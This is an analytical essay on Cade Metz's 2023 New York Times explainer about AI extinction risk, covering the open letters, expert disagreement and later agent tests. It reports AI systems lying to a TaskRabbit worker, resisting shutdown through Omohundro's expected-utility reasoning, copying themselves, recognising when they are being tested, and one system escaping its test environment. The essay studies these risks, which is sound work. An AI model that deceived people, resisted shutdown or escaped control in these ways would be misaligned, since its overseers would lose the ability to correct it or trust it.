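# Cade Metz's New York Times explainer "How Could A.I. Destroy Humanity?"

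## What the article says and what prompted it

The New York Times published "How Could A.I. Destroy Humanity?", a short explainer by its technology reporter Cade Metz, on 10 June 2023. Eleven days earlier, hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction. Metz wanted to tell general readers what the signatories feared and whether anything AI systems could already do justified that fear. The subject has since entered ordinary politics. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and in September 2026 he was calling senators to a briefing on the dangers.

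Metz uses little technical vocabulary, but four terms make the article easier to discuss. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network (a mathematical system that learns skills by analysing data) that has learned from large amounts of text to generate text. An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition is wider than Metz's headline because it includes outcomes that need not kill anyone, such as humans losing control of their society, which Anthony Aguirre, whom Metz quotes, describes.

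### The two open letters

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came first. It was dated 22 March 2023, and its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. Their worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by 5 May the institute counted 27,565. Matt O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign and rejected a voluntary pause.

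Some of those leaders also signed the extinction statement, which asked much less of them. The Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, head the list of signatories. The chief executives of three leading labs appear soon after them: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Time later put the total at more than 500. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed. Yann LeCun, the Meta scientist who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either.

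Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told O'Brien that the statement was short because the signatories might not agree on which risks were most likely or what to do about them, but could all support a single sentence. He also told the Times that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message", a remark repeated in CJR's *Q&A* (2023), in the Columbia Journalism Review. According to its short preamble, the statement was also meant to show experts how many of their colleagues took the most severe risks seriously. David Krueger, the computer scientist who initiated the statement, later told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that the subject had been taboo for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it.

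The statement's wording helped it attract many signatures, but may have made it too easy to sign. Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed although he does not think AI poses a risk of extinction. He had read the sentence as ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as a danger to take seriously but not panic about, and the headlines surprised him. A signature on the statement is therefore fairly weak evidence of what the signatory expected to happen, and no evidence of how they expected it to happen.

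### What Metz brought to the story

Metz had known the field for years. His book *Genius Makers* (Metz, 2021) tells the history of neural networks through the lives of Hinton and other researchers. Its first chapter begins in 1958 with the Perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in Washington with backing from the US Navy. After about fifty examples, the machine could tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. The next morning's Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. By the early 1970s, researchers had all but abandoned the idea. This history gave Metz good reason to be wary of forecasts about AI and of newspapers that repeat them. But the book also describes how neural networks came back from the fringes of science and took over the industry, so Metz knew that the doubters had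 been wrong too.

Then, on 1 May 2023, Metz reported that Hinton had left Google, and CNN credited the Times with the news. Hinton told the Times that he could not see how to stop "bad actors" from misusing the technology. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he also feared a flood of fake content and the loss of jobs. He thought that companies should not scale their systems up further until they knew whether they could control them. In a tweet reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), Hinton objected that Metz had implied he left in order to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company.

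### The article from start to finish

The Oman Observer's *How could AI destroy humanity?* reprints the explainer with its subheadings. Metz opens with the extinction statement and complains that it was the latest in a series of warnings "notably light on details".

Metz's remark is plainly fair to the statement, and other journalists had noticed the same lack of detail. The Week's *How could AI cause human extinction?* quotes a similar line from the Times, that researchers sometimes stop short of explaining how the disruption would come about. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) also called the details scant, but reported that the Center had circulated a summary just before releasing the statement, giving four ways in which, according to Bengio, an AI system might come to act against human interests. The pause letter has a footnote listing twelve works on the risks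 of AI, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. In the same month as the explainer, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sorted the dangers into four categories, beginning with malicious use, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The details were therefore available in other documents, but newspaper readers lacked a short, readable version, which Metz was offering to write.

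Metz tries to answer the question in his title in "The scary scenario." He supposes that companies, governments or independent researchers give powerful AI systems all kinds of work, including warfare, and that the systems then do things nobody wanted and resist attempts to shut them down. Bengio and Aguirre support the idea, and between their comments Metz tells the old parable of a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which turns everything, including people, into paper clip factories. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, closes the passage by dismissing the whole idea.

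Metz answers "Not quite" to the question "Are there signs AI could do this?" As evidence, he cites AutoGPT, an early and unreliable AI agent, and a test in which a system failed to replicate itself. Connor Leahy, founder of the AI company Conjecture, predicts that such systems will work one day.

Under the next subheading, "Where do AI systems learn to misbehave?", Metz answers that they learn it from their data. He explains that neural networks learn from more text than even their creators can understand, and so behave in unexpected ways. One system, for example, lied to a human worker to get past a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. This explanation fits poorly with the passage just before it, which describes Leahy's worry that a system given an ordinary instruction, such as "make some money", could do harm in carrying it out. Absorbing a bad habit from text is a different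 fault from pursuing an ordinary goal in a harmful way, and cleaner data would do little about the second. Metz doesn't connect the two.

In the last section, "Who are the people behind these warnings?", Metz traces the alarm to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and to the rationalists and effective altruists who took up his ideas, and he ties both of the organisations behind the letters to that movement. An essay from Brookings, the Washington think tank, instead traces the alarm back to a 2014 warning by the physicist Stephen Hawking, with Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell.

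Metz doesn't include anyone's estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. He also mentions the pause letter without saying that its signatories wanted a pause, so someone who read only this article would learn that experts were frightened but not what they proposed to do about it.

### Whom Metz quotes

Four people speak in the article. Bengio, Aguirre and Leahy are worried and Etzioni is not, and the space is as lopsided as the numbers: about 125 words of direct speech for the three, 16 for Etzioni. His 16 words amount to saying that "hypothetical" would be a polite description of the talk about existential risk. That is a verdict with no reason attached. Metz had just faulted the signatories for leaving out the details, and it is a pity that he did not press the sceptic for some as well. (Etzioni was no stranger to him. The publisher's page for *Genius Makers* carries Etzioni's praise for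 the book, which tells us that Metz turned to someone he knew and probably not much more.)

All three of the worried people Metz quotes had signed the pause letter. He identifies Aguirre as a founder of the institute behind it and says Bengio signed it, but he does not mention that Leahy did too.

The article names Hinton, Yudkowsky, Musk, Altman and Hassabis but doesn't quote them. Hinton's absence is the most surprising, since he had explained his fears to the Times less than six weeks earlier. The article also doesn't quote anyone from the Center for AI Safety, although the center's statement prompted it and Hendrycks was giving interviews, including to the Times.

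The article also leaves out anyone who thinks that the harms AI already causes matter more than extinction. Such people were easy to find. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had accused the industry of using talk of monsters to distract from its own practices, and CJR quoted her three days before the explainer appeared. She is also the lead author of the first work in the pause letter's footnote. Without such a critic, the article covers only the disagreement over whether the catastrophe is possible or ridiculous, and not whether it deserves the attention.

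### Belief and doubt in the choice of words

Metz does not tell his readers what to think of the warnings, though his phrasing keeps nudging them, and in both directions.

Metz calls the people who issue the warnings the tech industry's "Cassandras". In Greek myth, Apollo gave Cassandra the gift of prophecy but, when she refused him, made sure nobody would believe her. She correctly foretold the fall of Troy. In everyday English, though, a Cassandra is often just somebody who keeps predicting disaster. Readers will take the word as a hint that the warnings are true if they remember the myth, and otherwise as a complaint that the warnings are tiresome. Metz may have meant either, or both.

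The phrase "the worriers", a few paragraphs later, leans only towards doubt. It makes a position that two Turing Award winners had reached by reasoning sound like a matter of temperament. The phrase also introduces the paper clip story, in which the machine "could get carried away", so a thought experiment about badly chosen goals reads rather like a joke.

"Or so the theory goes" is probably the line that helps the doubters most, because of where Metz puts it. It comes right after the worried side's most forceful passage, in which Aguirre describes a big machine that runs the economy and that nobody can turn off. Immediately after the line, Metz reports that other experts find the premise ridiculous.

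Near the top, Metz states in his own voice that "Today's AI systems cannot destroy humanity", which will reassure a nervous reader. Nobody on the worried side disputed this, because the argument was about later systems. Bengio says much the same in the article, and Hendrycks had told O'Brien that nobody was blaming GPT-4 or the ChatGPT of the day. By adding that some current systems "can barely add and subtract", Metz invites the reader to conclude that dangerous ones must be far off, but that doesn't follow without knowing how fast the systems are improving. He then leans the other way by asking why "the people who know the most about AI" are so worried. This wording implies that only the signatories have that expertise, which Etzioni and LeCun would surely contest.

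Elsewhere Metz nudges readers towards belief. After listing AutoGPT's failures, he remarks, again in his own voice, that in time "those limitations could be fixed". He writes, without hedging, that the system in the Captcha test "lied". The last section also opens with Yudkowsky's "community of believers", a phrase that suggests a sect, and closes with Hinton and Bengio and an award that Metz likens to a Nobel Prize. The same facts in the reverse order would have left his readers much more sceptical.

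## The scenarios and the experts who argue about them

In the explainer's scenario, people hand more and more work to AI systems and then connect them to power grids, stock markets and weapons. One of the systems does something nobody wanted and resists when people try to stop it.

The part about people is easy to accept, since companies tend to automate whatever they can automate cheaply. The part about the machine is less convincing. Metz writes only that AI systems in control of vital infrastructure "could cause problems", and he doesn't explain why software would resist its owners. A sceptical reader could reasonably give up at that point, since computers often malfunction but hardly anyone has seen one resist.

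### Why a paper clip machine would resist

The paper clip story ought to fill this gap, but Metz leaves out that the machine does exactly what its design requires and resists anyone who tries to change its goal. In his version, it gets carried away. The story comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where the Oxford philosopher Bostrom used it to show that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal might be to serve humanity, or to make as many paper clips as possible. Later in the paper, he supposes that well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the system's goals, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paper clip factories.

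Bostrom argued that a machine would resist having its goal changed because the change would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. A machine built to make paper clips will make fewer of them if it lets engineers rewrite that goal. He found this reassuring as well as alarming, because a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly for the same reason. He concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would carry the least overall risk.

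Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, extended the reasoning about changing a machine's goal to switching the machine off. In a 2008 talk in Memphis, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He described its preferences with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. The robot picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its number. Suppose each game counts for one, the robot expects to play another 1,000 games if it keeps running, and blocking the off switch works one time in ten. Resisting the shutdown then has an expected utility of 100, while allowing it has an expected utility of zero, so the robot resists without needing any fear of death.

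By similar calculations, a machine would do better to get more computers, copy itself and protect its goal from alteration. These are instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any final goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, allowed for a few exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, split the general argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. The paper clip example needs both theses to explain how a very intelligent machine could have such a trivial goal and why that would be dangerous.

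*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, is sceptical of this idea. Ordinary chess programs do seem to count against it. They choose only among legal chess moves, so a program can play far better than any human without ever protecting itself from being unplugged. Omohundro's argument applies only to a system that has a picture of the wider world, including itself and its off switch, and chooses its actions in that world by their effect on its goal. He expected almost every sufficiently powerful AI to end up like that, which is a much bigger claim than the one about the chess robot, and he supported it less well. His main argument was that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources (someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles), so a self-improving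 system would remove its own inconsistencies. But a system could have fully consistent preferences that concern only the chessboard.

### Making money by any means

Connor Leahy's example in the explainer is much closer to ordinary life. He argues that an AI system with a goal like "make some money" might break into banks, start a revolution in a country where it holds oil futures, or copy itself when someone tries to turn it off. All three actions follow fairly easily from the goal. Stealing is a quick way to get money, and nothing in the goal counts against it. Oil futures are contracts to buy oil later at a price agreed now, so they gain value if a revolution cuts the supply. A system that is turned off can't make money, so it has a reason to copy itself. Money is also useful for most other goals. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), even a chess robot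 seeks money to pay for chess books and tutors.

Twelve days after the explainer appeared, Leahy went through the example at greater length with Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, in the episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). He asked Greenberg to imagine a thousand copies of a system as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, with no fear or mercy, all trying to maximise money. Greenberg could see them turning to blackmail, but objected that there was still a big gap between that and the end of the world, and that they would first have to become much more powerful. Leahy thought they very likely would, for the same reason that anyone would take a pill that made them ten times smarter.

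Instrumental goals don't fully close Greenberg's gap. They explain why a system would try to gain power, but not whether it would succeed against banks, armies and other AI systems that are trying to stop it. That depends on how capable the system is, which we can't work out by reasoning about its goals. Leahy admitted that he dislikes giving concrete scenarios because people find one flawed detail and then dismiss the whole class of arguments. He has a point, and his reluctance may explain some of the vagueness that Metz complained about, but it also makes the argument hard to check.

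Greenberg also asked whether a really intelligent system wouldn't know that its owner did not mean it to commit crimes. Leahy replied that the system might well know, and that the problem was whether it cared. ChatGPT could explain what its makers intended, but people could still get it to ignore their intentions with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its rules. Nobody could fix this by looking inside, because a neural network consists of billions of numbers that training has set and that researchers could barely interpret. (Leahy first said they had "no idea" how the systems work, and when Greenberg objected he revised this to "basically no idea".)

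His answer also helps connect the pursuit of goals with the bad habits learned from data, which Metz treats separately. A neural network gets its tendencies from training, not from a goal that engineers type in, and some of those tendencies may be ones nobody chose. If a company builds the network into an AI agent that plans ahead, the agent could have the kind of reasons Omohundro describes to protect those tendencies from correction.

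In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture, which had set out to align AI with human values, was winding down. He also said he would become US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that tries to persuade governments to prevent the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

### Aguirre's gradual route

In Anthony Aguirre's scenario, businesses and governments let AI make one decision after another because each handover saves time or money, and eventually the economy can't run without it. In the explainer, he compares turning it off at that point to shutting down the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. The index has no off switch, and anyone who wanted to close all the companies in it would have to do without the wages, food, medicine and electricity they provide. People's dependence on these companies keeps them running, so an AI in the same position wouldn't need to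 be cunning or resist being turned off.

Aguirre's argument is separate from the paper-clip one, though Metz places them so close together that they seem to describe the same machine. An objection to one often doesn't affect the other. If Omohundro is wrong about AI systems protecting themselves, for example, Aguirre's argument is no weaker. Leahy had moved toward an argument like Aguirre's. He told Greenberg that he used to answer "we'll turn it off" with a story about a robot that has to fetch coffee and so blocks its off button. By 2023 he preferred to point out that companies' share prices depended on deploying AI everywhere and that hobbyists were running open-source models at home, so there would be no single button to press.

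The best argument against Aguirre is that a slow process gives people time to notice that something is going wrong. But noticing may not help much if any company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't.

It is less clear that Aguirre's scenario answers the question in Metz's headline. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their destiny, from a loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but leave people considerable freedom in their private lives. They count only the loss of autonomy as an existential risk. Aguirre's machine that runs society could bring about either. The paper also describes how the gradual route could end in actual destruction. In that scenario, millions of AI systems, each no smarter than a person, run much of the economy and many weapons,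 and then come into conflict with humans.

In a later interview with Clearer Thinking, Aguirre explained why good intentions in the machine would not be enough for him. He distinguished alignment from control. Parents want what is good for their children but don't take orders from them, while employees may follow a chief executive whose aims they don't share. An economy run by kind machines would therefore still be out of human control, and people would have to hope that the machines stayed kind.

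### "One, two, five years?"

Yoshua Bengio told Metz that existing systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk, then asked, "But in one, two, five years?" and answered that there was too much uncertainty. He didn't predict a catastrophe by any of those dates, so its absence after more than three years doesn't count much against him. Two weeks after the explainer appeared, he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023) that many experts thought superhuman abilities could arrive in just a few years, but that they could also take decades.

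Bengio had set out his reasons that May in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He starts from two hypotheses. The first is that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine. The second is that a computer with human-level learning would overtake us, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read the whole internet. He concludes that people could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals, and that it could go rogue unless its goals guaranteed human well-being. In his example, someone asks an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus to reduce the number of people. He agrees with the objection that "could" doesn't mean "will", but replies that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe and that even a slight mismatch in goals might matter a great deal if the system were far more powerful than we are.

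The essay also contains two points that would have improved the explainer. Bengio thought that the language models of the day had little or no agency, but that Auto-GPT showed how people could turn them into systems that pursue goals. He also thought the easiest danger to understand was a person deliberately building a rogue AI to kill people. The explainer hardly mentions human malice, apart from a reference to criminals.

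Bengio wrote in 2023 that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency, only a scientific understanding of the world. By April 2026 he was scientific director of LawZero, which is trying to build a "Scientist AI" along those lines. Critics doubt that the method will work as well in practice as in theory, and worry that it will arrive too late because the leading companies are moving so fast.

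### Etzioni's missing reasons

Oren Etzioni had been giving reasons for his scorn since at least 2016, and Metz could have used any of them. That year, Etzioni argued in an MIT Technology Review essay that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that he asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when we will achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything beyond 25 years as outside the foreseeable future, which let him say that more than nine in ten did not foresee superintelligence.

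In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked the experts he surveyed about a threat. Russell had himself answered that superintelligence was "more than 25 years" away, and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. He and Dafoe remarked that Etzioni could as easily have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They also cited Bostrom's survey of the most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly.

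Dafoe and Russell clearly win the argument about the survey. A distant danger is still a danger, and they gave climate change as an example. Their figure is somewhat ambiguous, though, because it combines researchers who feared an existential catastrophe with those who expected only an outcome that was "on balance bad". Etzioni's published reply was short and gracious. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, repeated that scientists should judge the risk by data, and left the remaining questions to be settled over time.

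He and Russell disagreed less than their quarrel suggests. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years or more, but not urgent. His next essay for MIT Technology Review, in 2020, was mainly about how we would know when it had become urgent. He proposed watching for "canaries", abilities that would warn us human-level AI was approaching: choosing and framing its own learning problems, driving as well as a person, doing a doctor's whole job, and holding a substantial conversation on a rich topic. Until these appeared, he thought, worrying was like Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss can justify almost anything. Once they did, there would be "ample time" to design off switches.

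*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a line-by-line critique on the rationalist forum LessWrong, argues that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon is not tiny, since it is higher than the chance of a car accident today, and people wear seat belts for that. The critique adds that if a dying canary means human-level AI is near, waiting for one leaves little time for work that might take many years. This second objection weakens the argument for canaries about as much as Dafoe and Russell weakened the argument from the survey.

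One canary had also died before Metz quoted Etzioni. In 2020 Etzioni had mocked Amazon's Alexa for failing to work out what "it" meant in a sentence about a trophy and a suitcase. By June 2023 anyone could have a long conversation with ChatGPT about almost anything. Metz would have told readers much more by asking Etzioni whether that had changed his mind than by quoting his quip.

Etzioni has kept his position since then, with one concession. Early in 2026, according to GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, he rejected the idea that AI was a new digital species and said AI agents were power tools, and still unreliable ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a fuller version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compare AI to electricity and the internet. In October 2026, Etzioni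 debated Max Tegmark of MIT. By Etzioni's account in *Etzioni on AI* (2026), they disagreed over whether an OpenAI system's escape from its test environment that summer was a case of rogue AI or of human error, but agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. Limiting access is meant to stop Metz's scenario at its second step, whatever one thinks of the later steps.

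### How much weight the experts can bear

Metz printed no estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, but experts have given some, and Axios collected several in September 2026. Hinton has put the chance at 10% to 20%, Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put it at over 10% within the next decade. These estimates may not agree as closely as they appear to, because only Hubinger's specifies a time frame. There are also no past cases on which to base any of them.

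Cappelen and colleagues show how to break such an estimate into parts. In their account, humanity survives if any one of four things happens: science stalls before AI becomes extremely powerful, people ban the research, the powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people reliably catch and disable the dangerous ones. If each has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is one in sixteen, or about 6%. Getting below 1% requires nearly 70% confidence in each. A sceptic can fairly object that this method treats destruction as the default outcome, which is the point in dispute, but it does show which assumptions an estimate depends on.

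Surveys reach more people than Axios did, but the results depend on whom the researchers ask and how. In 2023, AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objects that the list of conferences left out those on AI and ethics. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most did not name existential risk. The surveys need not conflict, because a researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something that is already happening.

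Testimony from experts such as Bengio and Leahy is good evidence about how AI systems work, including how people build agents out of language models and how little anyone can read in a neural network. Their willingness to sign is also evidence that the danger isn't a silly idea. It is poor evidence of how likely the danger is, because building AI doesn't make anyone good at forecasting, and equally distinguished researchers disagree. Dafoe and Russell recall that Lord Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Eminent enthusiasts can be badly wrong too, as were the researchers who promised too much for the Perceptron. Researchers can investigate some of the dispute without relying on anyone's authority, by putting an AI agent in a test environment, trying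 to shut it down and seeing what it does.

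## The tests and demonstrations, and what later ones found

Metz cites AutoGPT and two tests as evidence that AI systems had begun to behave like the ones in his scenario. In one test, a system failed to copy itself, and in the other, a system lied to get past a Captcha. He gives each example only a few sentences and doesn't name the system or the testers in either test. Both tests were part of the work that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, did on GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The center's testing team later became a separate organisation, METR, which still runs some of the most widely quoted tests of AI agents.

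### AutoGPT and the agents that followed

The game designer Toran Bruce Richards built AutoGPT by wrapping a fairly simple program around GPT-4. A user types in a goal, such as making money, and the program prompts GPT-4 to break the goal into tasks and put them in order. GPT-4 only produces text, so the program carries out the first task, perhaps by searching the web or running code. It then stores the result in a memory outside the model, sends it back to GPT-4 with a request for the next step, and repeats the process.

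AutoGPT quickly became the most popular project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger thezvi wrote that it had accomplished "absolutely nothing", though he allowed that some people found it useful for market research. It strayed from its tasks, left jobs half finished and repeated itself. The loop makes such failures likely because each new plan depends on the result of the last step, so an error in reading one result carries into later steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from an error will finish a 50-step job about 8% of the time. At 99%, it will finish about 60% of the time, so a small gain in reliability makes much longer jobs possible.

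thezvi expected gains of this kind. He also thought it was good that people were building agents while the models were still weak, since the world would then meet dangerous ones gradually. Someone had already told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy the human race, with no effect, and Metz could have used this to show that a system may have a murderous goal simply because a person typed it in. The writer Sarah Constantin, whom thezvi quotes, agreed that a powerful agent with goals would be dangerous but did not expect one in the 2020s. In her view such an agent would need an understanding of cause and effect, and goals that stayed the same as its picture of the world changed.

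Metz wrote that the limitations could be fixed in time, and for software tasks they largely have been overcome. METR measures this progress with a time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a given reliability. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them, then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

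log(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log h − log t)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b says how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is one half. The horizon h is therefore the length of task that the agent completes half the time. It measures how hard a task is, and the agent itself usually finishes much faster than a person would.

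METR estimated GPT-4's horizon at 5.4 minutes, according to figures dmccreary reproduces in *AI Doubling Rate*. In March 2025, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) found that the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes and that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is roughly 300 times GPT-4's horizon, but the comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks over that period.

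The overall trend is more certain than any single estimate on it. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, in which case a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, so equal multiples don't represent equal progress.

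A bigger problem is that most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, while much real work doesn't. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met its standard for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecasts were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Those internal horizons were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human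 Work* (2026).

These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon replace most office workers. They are much less reassuring about Metz's scenario, because success at breaking into a computer can be checked, and poor judgement makes a capable agent more dangerous.

Metz's most outdated remark is that some systems "can barely add and subtract." AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled that decades-old problem with a counterexample.

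### The system that couldn't copy itself

Metz spends only two sentences on the replication test. Beth Barnes, who led the testing team, described the work in an interview in Asterisk's AI issue, *03*. Her team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could set up a copy of itself on another server and earn the money to keep it running if nobody tried to stop it. They tested the steps that looked hardest. When GPT-4 failed, they asked whether it would have succeeded with slightly different tools, and then gave it those tools.

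The team also sometimes chose the most promising of several options the model produced, or corrected facts it had made up. They did this because they could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task) and wanted to allow for what fine-tuning might add. Even with this help, GPT-4 fell short. When asked to run an email scam, it knew the steps but took them in the wrong order.

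Metz reported the result correctly. It was stronger than he made it sound, because the model failed even with people helping it, but it was also quite narrow. Barnes thought existing models could already do many of the basic parts of making money, getting resources and copying themselves, and that outright success was no longer far off. Later in 2023 her team published a fuller set of 12 tasks, from searching Wikipedia to carrying out a phishing campaign. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) found that the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released could do three more of them than an earlier version.

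In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a larger test called RepliBench. It divides replication into four parts: getting resources, getting hold of the model's own files, installing them on another computer, and keeping the copy running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It still had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long, and the institute concluded that none of the five models was a credible threat. That conclusion predates the newest public models, which are far beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its 50-minute horizon.

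Neither test shows whether a system would copy itself without being told to, as the arguments about instrumental goals suggest it would. Barnes said her team mostly tested ability. She explained that good behaviour is harder to establish because testers can try far fewer prompts than users will, and because a model that can detect a test might behave well until the test is over. METR reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of ability, often because the surroundings look fake. A failed replication test is therefore decent evidence that a model can't currently copy itself, but restraint in a staged test becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour as models improve.

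### Who hired the TaskRabbit worker

In the Oman Observer's reprint of the explainer, the system in the Captcha story "was able to hire a human online" and lied when the human asked whether it was a robot.

GPT-4 did lie to the worker. Boing Boing (2023) reproduces the account of the exchange in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The worker, from the odd-job site TaskRabbit, jokingly asks whether he is dealing with a robot. GPT-4 reasons that it should not reveal that it is one and should make up an excuse, then tells him it has trouble seeing images. OpenAI also mentions that the testers had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, which Metz omits.

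"Hire" is much harder to defend. GPT-4 had no working web browser, so it wrote commands, such as to type certain words into a box, and a person carried them out. The Alignment Research Center's own record shows GPT-4 writing an advertisement that offered $20 to anyone who would open an account for it at 2captcha, a service that solves Captchas for a fee. The testers suggested using TaskRabbit and later had to remind GPT-4 that it could ask a human. The testers also paid. According to the blogger thinkingaides, in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, they supplied the details of a debit card with $250 on it, and getting a human to open the account was the only task they set at the start.

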